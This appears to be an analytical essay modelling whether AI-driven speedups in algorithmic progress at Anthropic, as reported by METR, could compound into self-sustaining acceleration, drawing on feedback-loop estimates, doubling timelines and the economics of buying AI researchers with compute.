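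The allowance for harder ideas could be much larger than hers. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and research effort would both normally triple each year, with λ and β equal to 1. If AI doubles the pace for six months, efficiency will be 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise be. Research effort must then be about 3.5 times as high (2 × 1.7) to maintain the doubled pace, which takes 12 times the labour. If AI instead triples the pace for a full year, efficiency will be nine times as high. Effort must then be 27 times as high (3 × 9), which takes more than 700 times the labour.

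The first result matches the 12-fold figure from the staff polls, while the second is far above anything Anthropic's staff have reported. Either AI really has tripled the speed of algorithmic progress for a year and ideas aren't getting harder to find as quickly as the calculation assumes, or other causes produced much of the speedup in the early months. METR found no sign of strongly diminishing returns, which favours the first explanation, but it thinks other causes were important in late 2025, which favours the second.

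### The step that leads to 2027

These estimates all describe the past year. To project from them to superintelligence, Cotra assumes that the acceleration compounds. More capable AI makes researchers faster, faster researchers make more capable AI, and each round takes less time. What she calls the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption when it extends recent trends in automation and research speed to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

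Anthropic's pace of progress doubled while it made about as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate. The table shows how long further doublings would take if the next one required the same amount of progress and later ones required that amount or more.

| Progress needed for each later doubling | From 2 to 4 times the old pace | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the one before | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
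| Twice as much | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Four times as much | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

In the top row, the waits keep shrinking, as in Solomonoff's model. In the middle row, progress speeds up steadily without exploding. In the bottom row, each acceleration takes longer than the last. All three rows start from the same doubling and are identical for the first year, so we can't use METR's measurement to determine which is right. Cotra's forecast is faster than even the top row. But she may be right that progress speeds up continuously within each doubling, and superintelligence might not require a pace 16 times the old one.

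METR's conclusion is more cautious. It found no clear bottleneck, so it sees a significant risk of further acceleration. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These underestimates are a good reason to take faster scenarios seriously, but they don't guarantee that forecasts will be too low again next year.

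### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September, derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

- how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises with research effort (λ/β)
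- how much research effort rises with AI capability
- how much AI capability rises with algorithmic efficiency

Once the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stop growing, progress still accelerates if the product is more than 1, but slows down if it is less than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They tentatively calculate that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

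Suppose that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by eight points, and that researchers must then triple their effort to keep progress at the same speed. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, eight points multiply it by 1.15⁸, or just over 3, so the better AI provides all the extra effort. If each point raises it by only 9%, eight points roughly double it, and the company has to make up the rest by hiring people or buying compute.

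On these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.6. It can't sustain itself, but it can still speed up progress while outside resources keep growing. Suppose extra staff and compute raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. The improved AI then adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 1%/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. With steadily growing resources, the algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, which is within Cotra's range of two to three.

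METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop still too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast because of AI and yet slow down again if its supply of new chips and staff stopped growing. Money would then matter more than before, because each increase in resources would have a larger effect.

The newer productivity reports do not clearly change this. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic's index would rise by about 29 points in a year. If researchers had gone from no AI help to being 12 times as productive over that year, their productivity would have grown by an average of about 9% per point. The true figure should be lower, because they were already using AI at the start. The latest doubling, from six times to 12, would amount to 15% per point only if it happened within five points, or about two months of progress. These comparisons assume that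 a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on Epoch AI's.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain, and estimates of how quickly AI ideas get harder to find differ enough to reverse the conclusion. If the threshold assumes that λ/β is about 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues found for AI, then Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.89 for language models would lower it to roughly 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. His figure of 0.83 for computer chess would raise the threshold to about 18%.

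Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of each point has also been increasing. A modest increase in the loop's strength could have a large effect, because a strength of 0.8 would multiply growth by five and a strength of 0.9 would multiply it by ten. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might be brief, because AI is likely to improve some parts of training more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55% of the original compute, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency could at most double until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help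 most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

Algorithms can also keep improving after models stop becoming much more capable. If a particular kind of model had a limit on what it could do, better algorithms would make it cheaper to train but not much better. A laboratory might then report large gains in efficiency and still be unable to reach the milestone.

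### Can money now buy researchers?

AI systems that do research change the argument from concentrated resources because a company can expand its research workforce by buying or renting chips, without outbidding rivals for experienced people or spending months training newcomers. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1. When people did the research, doubling a company's chips without hiring anyone raised research effort by a factor of about 1.4. If AI does all the research labour, the company can use half of the new chips to run more AI researchers and half to run more experiments. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles.

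Anthropic has not reached that point, because people still direct the work and make the most important contributions. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how close it is. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of a developer's research budget goes to running AI systems that do research. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI came from Anthropic's spending.

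Revenue from successful models pays for chips, which creates another loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of such economic loops adds to the strength of the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, economic loops with a combined strength of just over 0.4 would make the acceleration self-sustaining. The economic loops would work more slowly, because building data centres and chip factories takes years, while a company can use a better model for research as soon as the model is trained.

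A leading company's advantage in capability can grow even if its rivals never fall further behind in time. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. If progress becomes twice as fast, the leader's six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. If it becomes four times as fast, the lead equals two years. This wider gap affects who reaches superintelligence first and how much stronger they are than their rivals, but it doesn't make superintelligence arrive any sooner.

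Concentration could bring the date forward if it let the best private model run on more chips. Suppose five companies have equal shares of compute, but only one has a model that doubles the speed of research. If they merged, they could use that model for research on the other four-fifths of the compute too. This is a new advantage of pooling, and it grows as companies keep their best models private for longer. But the leader could get much the same effect without a merger by selling its rivals access to the model.

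Smaller companies would also benefit from such access. Suppose a company has a tenth of the leader's researchers and a tenth of its experimental compute, and so produces a tenth of the research effort. If cheap AI researchers let it match the leader's labour, its effort rises to 32% of the leader's when σ is 1, but only to 18% when σ is 0.5. Its main handicap is then a shortage of chips for experiments, which more AI researchers can't fully make up for.

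Anthropic's reasons for the redactions suggest that rivals could copy at least some of its methods. McCandlish wrote that revealing what was driving the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. Such information would help them little if the whole advantage came from owning more chips. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so the company had a financial reason to keep it secret whether or not publishing it would be dangerous.
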